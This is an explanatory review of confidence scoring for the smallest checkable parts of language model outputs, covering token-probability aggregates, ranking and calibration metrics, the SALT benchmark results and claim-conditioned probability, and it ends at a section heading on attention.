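# Confidence scores for the smallest checkable parts of language model outputs: trained functions and extra signals beyond token probability

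## Units, confidence functions and what it means to separate right from wrong

A confidence score is a number attached to a model's output that should be higher when the output is correct. The simplest score for a large language model covers a whole answer, but such a score is hard to use when the answer is long. A biography, a program or a table of figures copied from an invoice usually contains both right and wrong parts, and someone correcting it needs to know which parts to check. Researchers have therefore moved to scoring smaller pieces, such as a single claim, name, matrix entry, line of code or form field.

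The easiest confidence scores to compute use the probability the model gave to each token, or fragment of text, it wrote. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested such scores on answers with a known correct value for every piece, and found that they often fail at the finest level. They called for confidence functions trained specifically for small pieces and for stronger signals beyond token probability. Judging either remedy depends on what counts as a piece, how a score is computed from token probabilities, and which correct pieces a good score should rank above which incorrect ones.

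### Tokens and atomic units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the token it produced, given all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. Multiplying the token probabilities of a string gives the model's probability for the whole string.

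Tokens are too small to judge for correctness. Amit and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix multiplication in which one entry of the true result is 135. If the model writes -130, a comparison of characters or tokens may give partial credit because both numbers contain a 1 and a 3, even though the entry is wrong and should get none. The whole matrix is too large a unit to judge, because a single wrong entry makes it count as wrong even if the other eight are right.

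Between these levels is the atomic unit, the smallest part of an output that a checker can judge right or wrong on its own, such as one entry in the matrix. Amit and colleagues define a unit as a run of consecutive tokens, so a seven-token answer might consist of a three-token unit followed by a four-token one. They count a unit as correct only if it matches the true string exactly, so 13 and -135 are both wrong if the true string is 135. Ordinary prose has no such clear boundaries between units. One sentence can hold several claims, and a person or a second model has to extract and check them, which introduces errors into the labels.

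A single score for a whole answer cannot show where an error is. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *CLUE*, call this problem "information entanglement". They asked GPT-3.5 several times who founded Apple, and one whole-answer measure gave four of the replies nearly the same uncertainty, between 0.81 and 0.84. When they split the replies into single pieces of information and measured how well the sampled replies supported each piece, uncertainty ranged from 0.004 for the names of the three founders to 7.97 for the sale of Ronald Wayne's stake. Wayne did sell his stake, so the high value reflects how few replies mentioned the sale rather than an error. The example shows that finer scores can differ across the parts of an answer, but testing whether those differences track errors requires labels for which parts are correct.

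### From token probabilities to a score for a unit

A confidence function is any rule that gives a unit a number meant to be higher when the unit is correct. Most units span several tokens, so a function based on token probability has to combine their probabilities. The table applies the usual aggregates to a unit with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and to a single-token unit with probability 0.6.

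| Aggregate | How to compute it | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.6 | More reliable unit by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logs | add the natural logarithms of the probabilities | -1.02 | -0.51 | one-token |
| Mean probability | average the probabilities | 0.73 | 0.60 | three-token |
| Median probability | take the middle probability | 0.80 | 0.60 | three-token |
| Maximum probability | take the highest probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | three-token |
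| Log-perplexity | average the logarithms and reverse the sign | 0.34 | 0.51 | three-token (lower is surer) |
| Perplexity | raise e to the power of the log-perplexity | 1.41 | 1.67 | three-token (lower is surer) |

Amit and colleagues evaluate these six and two more, the mean and the maximum entropy of the unit's tokens. Entropy is the sum of -p log p over the vocabulary, so it requires the full distribution at each step, not just the probability of the chosen token. It is high when the model spreads its probability widely. For a chosen token with probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 if a single rival has the other 0.5, and 2.65 if fifty rivals have 0.01 each.

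The sum of logs disagrees with the other aggregates in the table because it is the logarithm of the product, here 0.36 against 0.60. Each additional token can only lower it. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) notes that longer sequences tend to receive lower confidence for this reason, and that researchers often divide by the length to correct for it. This correction may not help if longer units are wrong more often, as long numbers may be in arithmetic, because the length penalty is then informative.

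The maximum has a more obvious weakness, which is that one near-certain token can hide an uncertain one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty in five reasoning models as how concentrated the next-token distribution was. On average, certainty was higher for the later fragments of a word than for the first, presumably because the later ones only complete a spelling. If a wrong surname has a first fragment at 0.30 and a second at 0.99, its maximum probability is 0.99 and its mean is about 0.65, even though the only real choice was the fragment at 0.30. Average certainty was also higher for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words. However, dropping the later fragments did not consistently improve the ranking of answers, so the problem goes beyond a few uninformative tokens.

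### Ranking, calibration and rare errors

A confidence function can be good at ranking, calibration or both. Ranking is how well it scores correct units above incorrect ones, whatever the absolute scores. Calibration is how closely its scores match the fraction of units that are correct. In a well-calibrated function, about 80% of the units scored 0.8 are correct.

For example, responses A and B each contain four units. Response A has three correct units, scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and one wrong unit, scored 0.88. Response B has one correct unit, scored 0.30, and three wrong units, scored 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20.

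The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the units into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct units in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of units in each bin. If the eight units are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin has an average score of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the lower bin has 0.28 and 0.25, so the ECE is about 0.07. Studies normally use more bins (Amit and colleagues use fifteen), which requires far more units.

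The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random correct unit has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving all eight scores would leave the AUROC unchanged but raise the ECE to 0.22. Giving every unit a score of 0.5 would make the ECE zero, because half the units are correct, but the AUROC would be 0.5. A perfectly calibrated function can therefore be useless for finding errors.

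In practice, a score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, the score with the best ranking was among the worst calibrated on several models. GPT-4.1-Mini's ranking was competitive, but its ECE exceeded 39 percentage points with every method. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because some scores order answers well on a badly distorted scale. Prioritizing order is reasonable for locating errors, since a distorted scale can be corrected afterwards with a table of observed accuracies, which is much easier than repairing a score that is calibrated but doesn't order the answers.

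When wrong units are rare, many studies report the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. For finding errors, precision is the share of flagged units that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong units that are flagged. If we flag the eight units in order from the lowest score up, precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7 as we reach each wrong unit. The average of these, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.83. Guessing would give a PR-AUC equal to the share of units that are wrong, which is 0.5 here. A PR-AUC therefore means little without the error rate, since 0.30 is six times better than guessing in a test set with 5% errors but worse than guessing in one with 40%.

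*ChainUQ* (2026), a paper on scoring model answers, describes PR-AUC as particularly informative when correct answers far outnumber incorrect ones, or the reverse. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the wider belief that PR-AUC is better than AUROC in such cases. They prove that it is not generally better, and that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where the class of interest is more common. When used to evaluate scores for units, PR-AUC could therefore reward a function for improving on the kinds of response that go wrong most often, even if the function still misses errors in otherwise sound responses.

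### Comparing across responses and within one

AUROC depends on which pairs of correct and wrong units are compared. Pooled AUROC compares units from all responses together, while within-response AUROC compares only units from the same response. Amit and colleagues call these macro-AUROC and micro-AUROC, terms they take from Wang and colleagues. Responses A and B together contain four correct and four wrong units, so pooled AUROC compares sixteen pairs.

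| Correct unit from | Wrong unit from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | 1 |
| B | B | 3 | 2 |
| A | B | 9 | 9 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| All | All | 16 | 12 |

Pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Within-response AUROC is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, an average of 0.5. The scores show that A is the better response but, on average, don't help find the errors within either response.

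Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relation for repeated attempts at the same problem, and it holds equally for units of the same response:

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here λ is the fraction of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same response. In the example λ is 6/16, the within part is 0.5 and the between part is 9/10, which gives 0.75 again. λ falls quickly as a test set grows. If 300 responses all have the same mix of right and wrong units, only one pair in 300 comes from a single response, so pooled AUROC almost entirely measures how well the score separates better responses from worse ones. Any score that is constant within a response, such as a whole-answer score copied onto each unit, has a within-response AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie, so it cannot locate an error within the response.

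Zhou and colleagues construct a more extreme example with whole answers. One question has nine correct answers out of ten, and all ten are scored 1. Another has one correct answer out of ten, and all ten are scored 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the AUROC for each question separately is 0.5. In their experiments on mathematics and science questions, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question, for every combination of model and measure. Bulut reconstructed a published result in which a model's internal signals seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of an attempt. The AUROC was 0.849 when attempts at different problems were pooled, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

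These experiments concern whole answers, so they do not establish how scores behave for units inside one answer, but they do show that the gap between the two forms of AUROC is large in real data. Pooled AUROC suits an operator who applies one threshold to thousands of outputs and reviews whatever falls below it, while within-response AUROC suits someone deciding which parts of a single long answer to check. Within-response AUROC excludes responses whose units are all correct or all wrong, because they contain no pairs of right and wrong units to compare. The result can also change depending on whether each response or each pair is weighted equally.

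### Why a probable token need not be a true one

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. Lin and colleagues write that the probability of a string s after a prompt x concerns only whether "s follows x, according to the training data". This probability can differ from the probability that the text is true, for several reasons.

Wording affects probability because the same fact can be phrased in many ways, which share the available probability. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a coin toss, where "heads" competes with "the coin landed on heads" although both describe one event. A correct answer in awkward wording can therefore score lower than a wrong answer in familiar wording. Some methods add up the probabilities of equivalent phrasings, but Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear where a phrase like "probably heads"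 belongs, and that a realistic output describes many events at once. Matrix entries and form fields are less affected than prose because they usually have one accepted form.

Each probability also depends on what the model has already written, including its mistakes. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace, the matching wrong nationality may then be highly probable. Errors tend to follow errors. In the data of Amit and colleagues, when 15% of an answer's earlier units were wrong, only about half of the next units were right.

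The last difficulty is that training can distort a model's probabilities. Text reflects habits of speech as well as facts. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Training a model to give good answers introduces a different distortion. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model must predict the next toss. To be right as often as possible, the model should always answer heads, with a probability of 1, even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. On this account, chat models are overconfident because their training should make them so, and Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to call this a calibration failure.

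The argument is convincing about calibration but less so about ranking. A model could assign 0.99 to answers that are usually right and 0.95 to answers that are often wrong, and the scores would still help separate the two. How well this ranking holds for single units has to be tested.

### Trained functions and auxiliary signals

Speech recognition had the same problem decades earlier. A recogniser weighs competing transcripts and can compute a probability for each word. *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, published in 2000, reports that these word probabilities tend to be too high because the recogniser computes them over only a subset of the possible transcripts. It describes a common practice of using an additional estimator to convert them into unbiased probabilities of correctness. The estimator can also use other features, but the recogniser's word probabilities were still among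 the most informative inputs.

Later work enlarged both the estimator and its inputs. Li, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-Directional Lattice Recurrent Neural Networks for Confidence Estimation*, trained a recurrent neural network that scores all the words in a graph of alternative transcripts. Kastanos, Ragni and Gales (2019), in *Confidence Estimation for Black Box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found that adding further information about words and their fragments brought significant gains. When recognisers began to output tokens, as language models do, a word could span several tokens, and *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (2021) proposed a small trained module that outputs one confidence score per word. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) obtained a strong baseline from a simple aggregate,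 dividing the logits by one learned constant, taking the negative entropy of each token and summing over the word.

In machine translation, Blatz and colleagues trained a classifier to separate correct from erroneous output. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) cites that work as a precedent for ConfidNet, a separate network that predicts how reliable an image classifier is on a given picture. The paper notes that a classifier always reports its highest class probability, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. If a classifier gives 0.6 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.1 to fox for a picture of a dog, it reports 0.6, although the probability of the true class is 0.3.

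The true-class probability would be a much better score. If it is above 1/2, no other class can exceed it, so the prediction must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must exceed it, so the prediction must be wrong. Nobody knows the true class of a new picture, so ConfidNet learns to estimate the true-class probability from labelled examples, using features from the classifier's inner layers. It beat strong baselines on every benchmark its designers tried, including tasks that label each pixel of an image. A claim or a line of code has no short list of classes, so its scorer usually learns from labels that say only whether it is correct.

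ConfidNet combines a trained confidence function with an auxiliary signal, but either can be used without the other. A trained confidence function has parameters fitted to units labelled correct or incorrect (or, in ConfidNet's case, to a target computed from the true labels). An auxiliary signal is information used to score a unit other than the probabilities of its own tokens.

| | Only the unit's own token probabilities | Auxiliary signals |
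|---|---|---|
| No fitting to labelled units | mean probability, sum of logs | agreement among repeated answers, as in Wang and colleagues |
| Fitted to labelled units | replacing a score with the share of correct units among similar scores, one of the calibration methods in Amit and colleagues | ConfidNet, which reads the classifier's internal features |

A trained function that uses auxiliary signals can be small. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) scores each word in a speech recogniser's output with a network that has one hidden layer of 64 units and 449 fitted parameters. The network takes five inputs per word: the word's summed token score, its rank among the alternatives, the cumulative scores of the words before and after it, and its number of tokens. The neighbouring words' scores are auxiliary signals. If such a system outperforms the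 sum of logs, the gain may come from the new inputs, the fitting, or both. Fitting the same network to the word's own token scores alone would help to separate these effects.

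## Token probabilities tested on outputs with known answers: the SALT benchmark

SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) is a benchmark that Amit and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A program generates each question together with its only acceptable answer. Checking a unit only requires comparing two strings, so mistakes by a human or model judge cannot explain a low AUROC.

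### Six tasks with one correct answer each

| Task | What the model has to write | Samples | Atomic units | Units per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | the output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 | 13 |
| First-order logic | every variable whose truth value follows from some formulas, with that value | 400 | 8,410 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | the entries of the product | 300 | 863 | 3 |
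| Kronecker product | each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 | 29 |
| DNA translation | the complement of a DNA strand (A becomes T, C becomes G, and the reverse) | 300 | 28,972 | 97 |
| Words collection | all the words of one kind in a passage, such as animals, in order | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,748 | 54,797 | 31 |

These answers are long mainly compared with those on multiple-choice tests, and the average matrix product has only about three entries. DNA translation supplies more than half of all units. Amit and colleagues compute each measure separately for each task and then average over the tasks. This keeps DNA from dominating the results, but it gives the 863 matrix entries the same weight as the 28,972 DNA units. They also built two other tasks, grid puzzles and mazes, but report them separately because they ran fewer models on them.

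Models made many errors even though the tasks have simple rules. On average, 37.8% of the units that models wrote were correct on DNA translation, compared with 39.5% on first-order logic and 68.0% on code. Models ranked similarly on SALT and on two established tests of knowledge and reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.84 for MMLU-Pro and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond.

Each model is prompted to put its final answer between fixed markers. Software extracts the answer, ignoring any reasoning before the markers, splits it into units at commas or spaces, and compares each unit with the true unit in the same position. The paper reports covering 55 models, 40 of them ordinary instruction-following models and 15 trained to reason at length before answering, although the list in its appendix has 64 entries. The open models range from 0.5 billion to 358 billion parameters, and the closed ones include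 GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Besides the eight functions based on token probability or entropy, Amit and colleagues tested six verbalized ones, which rely on asking the model about its own answer. For P(True), they asked the model whether some content was correct and compared its probabilities for the words "True" and "False". In the other method, they asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. They asked each question about the whole response and about the separate units, listing all the units in a single prompt. In a third version, used as a control, they assigned the whole-response value to every unit.

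### Ranking lines and ranking atomic units

A line in SALT is a larger group of units, such as a row of a matrix. Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for atomic units (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹). This p-value comes from a paired Wilcoxon test, which compares the two levels case by case, so it shows that the gap is consistent but not that it is large. For many models, within-response AUROC for atomic units was between 0.45 and 0.7. Even at 0.7, a wrong unit scores higher than a correct one from the same response in three out of ten comparisons. However, calibration, measured by ECE, was on average slightly better for atomic units than for lines.

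Amit and colleagues also plotted the scores of correct and incorrect units and found that the two distributions overlap heavily. They conclude that raw token-level signals are "inherently insufficient" for finding errors at this level. The plots they show cover matrix multiplication and DNA translation and use maximum probability as the score. That is not their best function for ranking, so the overlap might be smaller with a better one.

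Part of the gap between lines and units would arise even if token probability were equally informative about both. If scores follow a bell curve and average half a standard deviation higher for correct units than for wrong ones, the AUROC for units is 0.64. If errors also cluster, so that a line of four units is either all correct or all wrong, and the four scores vary independently, averaging them halves the noise and raises the AUROC for lines to 0.76. Real lines mix right and wrong units, and neighbouring scores move together, but the arithmetic still suggests that a unit's token probabilities may carry a weak signal rather than none, and that its neighbours' scores could help strengthen it.

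### Which functions rank and calibrate best

Amit and colleagues compared each pair of functions on more than 500 results, matched by model, task, prompt and unit size. The sum of logs ranked best for both lines and atomic units. Maximum probability had the lowest ECE by a tiny margin. Verbalized functions did significantly worse on both measures than functions based on token probability.

All six aggregates of token probability rank one-token units in the same order, so the advantage of the sum of logs must come from longer units, which it penalises. If longer units in SALT are wrong more often, a score that only counts tokens would also rank units better than chance. The study does not include such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the model's probabilities and how much from length.

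Most of the eight functions give values outside the range from 0 to 1, so measuring ECE requires a conversion. Binned calibration lowered ECE the most. It divides the range of scores in a training set into 5, 10 or 100 bins of equal width, finds the share of correct units in each, and gives that share to every new unit whose score falls in the bin. However, it harmed ranking, because units in the same bin get the same score. If sums of logs run from -20 to 0, for example, the top one of five bins contains every unit with a probability between about 0.02 and 1.

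Calibration also worsens as an answer goes on. Models were more accurate early in an answer than late, and Amit and colleagues found that the ECE of the uncalibrated mean probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to above 0.5 near the end, most likely because the probabilities stayed high while accuracy fell. If so, a unit's position would be an auxiliary signal that is easy to compute, and it should be the first one to try. Nobody has reported how well position alone ranks the units in SALT.

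The best function on SALT also may not be the best elsewhere. Amit and colleagues ranked the eight functions by their results on SALT's lines and by their results on AIME, a mathematics competition. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. The agreement was weaker for atomic units, and SALT's rankings generally agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro.

### How earlier errors lead to later ones

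Units late in an answer are often wrong when earlier ones are wrong. The earlier errors may cause the later ones, or a hard question may produce errors throughout. To distinguish between these explanations, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers to the DNA task. In that task, the correct value of each unit depends only on the input, so editing one unit does not change the correct values of the others.

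The researchers picked a target position in an answer and changed some of the units before it, replacing either wrong units with the right ones or right units with random wrong ones. They kept the question the same, had the model write the target unit again, and compared the result with what the same model wrote after its original text. The analysis covers 4,910 original cases and more than 46,000 edited versions of them.

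| Which earlier units changed | Average effect of corrupting units | Average effect of fixing units |
|---|---|---|
| Any before the target | -23 points | +12 points |
| Any before the target, adjusting for the last ten | -21 points | +8 points |
| The last ten | -24 points | +6 points |
| The last ten, adjusting for all earlier units | -16 points | +3 points |

The effects are percentage-point changes in the chance that the target unit is correct. In every version of the analysis, corrupting units lowered this chance more than fixing units raised it. The averages combine small and large edits, though, so they don't compare fixing one unit with corrupting one. After each effect was adjusted for the other, the correctness of the whole preceding answer had about twice as large an effect as the correctness of the last ten units.

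The predicted chance that the next unit is correct fell by 43 percentage points as the answer grew, with the correctness of earlier units held constant. Roughly the first 67 units accounted for 95% of that fall. Amit and colleagues describe this as an association because they did not assign lengths at random. They call it a bounded background effect, but it is large enough that, after a fully correct start, the predicted chance falls from 0.92 at the beginning of the answer to about 0.23 at the greatest lengths they studied. They also caution that random edits spread evenly over an answer may have different consequences from models' natural mistakes.

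Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar result on a different task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100, which fell as the share of inserted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

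In SALT, by contrast, Amit and colleagues found that reasoning models were no more resilient to earlier mistakes than instruction-following ones. The two findings may be compatible, because the thinking models of Sinha and colleagues reasoned again at each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, whereas a model answering a SALT question reasons once and then writes out the whole answer. The SALT comparison of reasoning models is also purely observational, so difficult questions could explain some of the result.

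These experiments suggest that an estimate of how many earlier units are correct could serve as an extra signal for a confidence function, although neither study tests this. Token probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, so the estimate could add information that a unit's own probabilities miss. The true number is unknown when a model is in use, so the function would have to infer it from the earlier units' scores, and any mistakes would carry forward. The share of correct units also changes slowly in a long answer, so the signal would probably be more useful for separating good responses from bad ones than for locating errors within one response.

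### Reasoning and the loss of ranking

Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained to reason. They also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps before answering. Both kinds of reasoning made answers more accurate but made the scores worse at ranking. The reported size of this decline differs between parts of the paper.

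| Change relative to an instruction-following model with an ordinary prompt | Share of units correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, main text | 78.2% better | 60.8% better | 23.3% worse |
| Reasoning model, appendix median | about 78% better | about 16% better | about 5% worse |
| Chain-of-thought prompt alone, appendix median | modest gain | not given | about 2% worse |
| Reasoning model with chain-of-thought prompt, appendix median | about 78% better | about 21% better | about 11.6% worse |

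All of these are relative changes. A model with an AUROC of 0.70 would drop to about 0.67 if it lost 5%, but to 0.54, close to guessing, if it lost 23.3%. The main text does not define the average it reports. If it is a mean, a few pairs with very large losses could pull it well away from the median, but the two accuracy figures are nearly the same, so this may not be the full explanation. The medians are the safer guide because the appendix defines them, and they indicate a real but fairly small loss for reasoning models with an ordinary prompt. The paper mainly measures ranking by AUROC pooled over lines, so the loss may differ for atomic units within a response.

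One likely cause is that a reasoning model produces its answer before it starts the part that SALT scores. The token probabilities in that part then mostly reflect how reliably the model copies its answer, which it can do equally well when the answer is wrong. Selection may also contribute. If reasoning prevents the mistakes that low probabilities used to expose, the remaining mistakes are harder to detect, and AUROC falls even if each unit's score is as informative as before.

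Tests on whole answers support the first explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. The entropy of its answers fell by almost three quarters. After reasoning, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave high probabilities even to wrong answers. Methods that compare several sampled answers degraded less than those that rely on the model's internal states or its own assessment. Repeated sampling may therefore be a more useful extra signal for reasoning models than for others, though this evidence is about whole answers.

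Reasoning may damage token probabilities while improving the confidence that models state in their answers. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to state their confidence in an answer. In 33 of 36 settings, reasoning models did better than comparable ordinary models on every measure of confidence. On trivia questions, for example, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.68 for the ordinary version, at nearly the same accuracy. The ordinary models tended to use only one or two levels of confidence, which produces many ties.

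### From the finding to the proposal

Because the scores overlap, Amit and colleagues call for either "stronger auxiliary signals" or "dedicated confidence functions trained specifically for atomic evaluation units". They suggest that SALT could supply the training data, since it can generate any number of labelled units. They also suggest that reinforcement learning using the same labels could help to improve ranking, which reasoning makes worse.

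The results are good evidence that people who need to find single errors should not rely on simple aggregates of token probability. They provide much less evidence about either remedy, trained functions or extra signals. Amit and colleagues did not test probes of hidden states, comparisons of repeated samples or functions that learn to combine several inputs. Binned calibration learns from labelled units, but its only input is an existing score, so it cannot separate two units that have the same score. The verbalized functions are the only extra signals in the study, and they did worse than token probability. They might still have helped when combined with token probability, but the study did not test this.

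A more serious complication is that SALT labels some units wrong even though they contain the right value. Suppose the animals in a passage are fox, owl, crab and hen, and the model writes "owl crab hen". Every word is one place too early, so matching by position counts all three as wrong. If a model should list twenty animals and omits only the eleventh, it writes nineteen correct names, but SALT marks ten right and nine wrong. The omitted name has no token and therefore no token probability. If token probabilities are equally high for the nineteen names, they cannot rank the ten above the nine, so the within-response AUROC is 0.5 even though none of the names is false.

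Amit and colleagues know of this problem and also tried the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to line up genetic sequences and which allows gaps when matching two lists. It raised the share of units counted as correct, especially in first-order logic, which confirms that such shifts occur. They still matched by position for the main results, because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix can be as harmful as a wrong number, and because alignment can hide extra units.

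That reasoning is persuasive for matrices but weaker for lists, where one omission is one mistake. Their example of the drawback is also doubtful. They say alignment gives a precision of 40% when the true answer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3. But both units the model wrote have a match, so precision as they define it would be 100%.

The reported results show how alignment changes precision but not how it changes AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the poor ranking comes from shifted units. Shifts may explain the low scores overall better than they explain the gap between lines and units, because an omission can also shift later lines. In the matrix tasks the shape of the answer is fixed, which should make shifts rarer, so poor ranking there would be better evidence that token probability does not identify wrong values.

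The gap between lines and units also varies by task. It is fairly small in DNA translation and much larger in words collection. Amit and colleagues consider whether this variation comes from what a unit depends on. A DNA unit needs only a small piece of the input, an entry in a matrix product needs a whole row and column, and a logical conclusion may need earlier conclusions. Dependence on earlier units cannot fully explain the variation, since words collection has a large gap even though each correct word follows from the passage alone. They mention shifts in position as another possible factor but do not claim a complete explanation.

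The right remedy depends on the cause. If much of the trouble comes from omissions, a signal that reveals skipped parts of the source might help, but a better measure of doubt about each written word will not. If the trouble comes from confident arithmetic mistakes, a second calculation would be more useful. A function trained on SALT's present labels could also improve its AUROC by marking everything after a suspected omission as wrong. That would be correct by the benchmark's rule, but it would send a person checking the list to nine good words instead of one gap.

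No later study appears to have trained or tested a confidence function on SALT. The paper by Amit and colleagues appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, in July 2026, and its page listed no linked model or dataset that month.

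## Signals that need no training: alternative words, attention and repeated sampling

Amit and colleagues scored units mainly from the probabilities of the tokens a model wrote. At each step, a model also assigns probabilities to words it does not write and computes attention weights that link each token to earlier ones. It can also generate several answers to the same prompt, which can then be compared. Some methods turn these signals into a confidence score without labelled errors. Labels for prose are expensive, so a trained confidence function has to beat these methods to justify its cost.

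### Alternative words: claim-conditioned probability

A low token probability doesn't always mean that a model is unsure of a fact. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about the next word. A model may spread probability over different facts it could give next, such as a person's graduation year or field of study. It may also spread it over different wordings, such as "art" and "painting", or over competing versions of one fact, such as painting, acting and sculpture. Only the third kind suggests an error, so their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) score removes the other two.

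To score a word, the method takes the ten most probable candidates for its position and substitutes each one for the word the model wrote. An entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, then compares each new version with the original. A candidate that implies the original keeps its meaning, while one that contradicts it gives a different value for the same fact. Neutral candidates would have started a different claim, so the method ignores them. The score is

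CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

where the written word counts as having the same meaning.

For example, suppose a model writes "She was born in 1958". The table gives two possible sets of probabilities for the last word.

| Candidate | Relation to "born in 1958" | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | same meaning | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1959 | contradicts | 0.10 | 0.30 |
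| 1957 | contradicts | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Michigan | neutral | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| poverty | neutral | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| CCP | | 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 | 0.45/0.90 = 0.50 |

The token probability of 1958 is 0.45 in both cases. In case A, most of the remaining probability belongs to words unrelated to the year, whereas in case B it belongs to other years. To calculate the uncertainty of the whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words such as "was" and "in" automatically score 1. If "born" scores 0.96, the claim has an uncertainty of 0.28 in case A and 0.52 in case B.

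Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write English biographies of 100 famous people and used GPT-4 to split the text into claims. They labelled the claims with FactScore, which automatically checks them against Wikipedia. The baselines were perplexity, maximum entropy, P(True) and the product of the token probabilities.

| Model | Claims labelled wrong | AUROC of CCP | Best baseline AUROC | PR-AUC of CCP | Best baseline PR-AUC |
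|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22% | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Jais 13B | 16% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

CCP had the best AUROC for every model and also beat the baselines in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The gain is consistent but limited. For Vicuna, the PR-AUC of 0.24 is barely above the 0.22 expected from guessing. GPT-3.5-turbo's low scores may be partly due to OpenAI's interface, which returned only five candidates per position.

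Some of the weakness may come from the labels, since FactScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of 100 Vicuna claims. Judged by the human labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 on those claims, compared with 0.72 for FactScore. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that CCP is competitive with a checker that can consult Wikipedia. However, only about 30 of the 100 claims were wrong, so the AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05. With FactScore's labels, CCP scored 0.74 on this sample but 0.66 on all of Vicuna's claims, so the sample was also easier than average.

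CCP is probably most useful for prose. In a matrix product, nearly every alternative to an entry contradicts it, so CCP has little irrelevant uncertainty to remove and should be close to the ordinary probability of the number. It may therefore help little on the SALT tasks where token probability ranks units poorly. *SymboUQ* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, still includes a score inspired by CCP among its training-free baselines.

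### Attention to the preceding token

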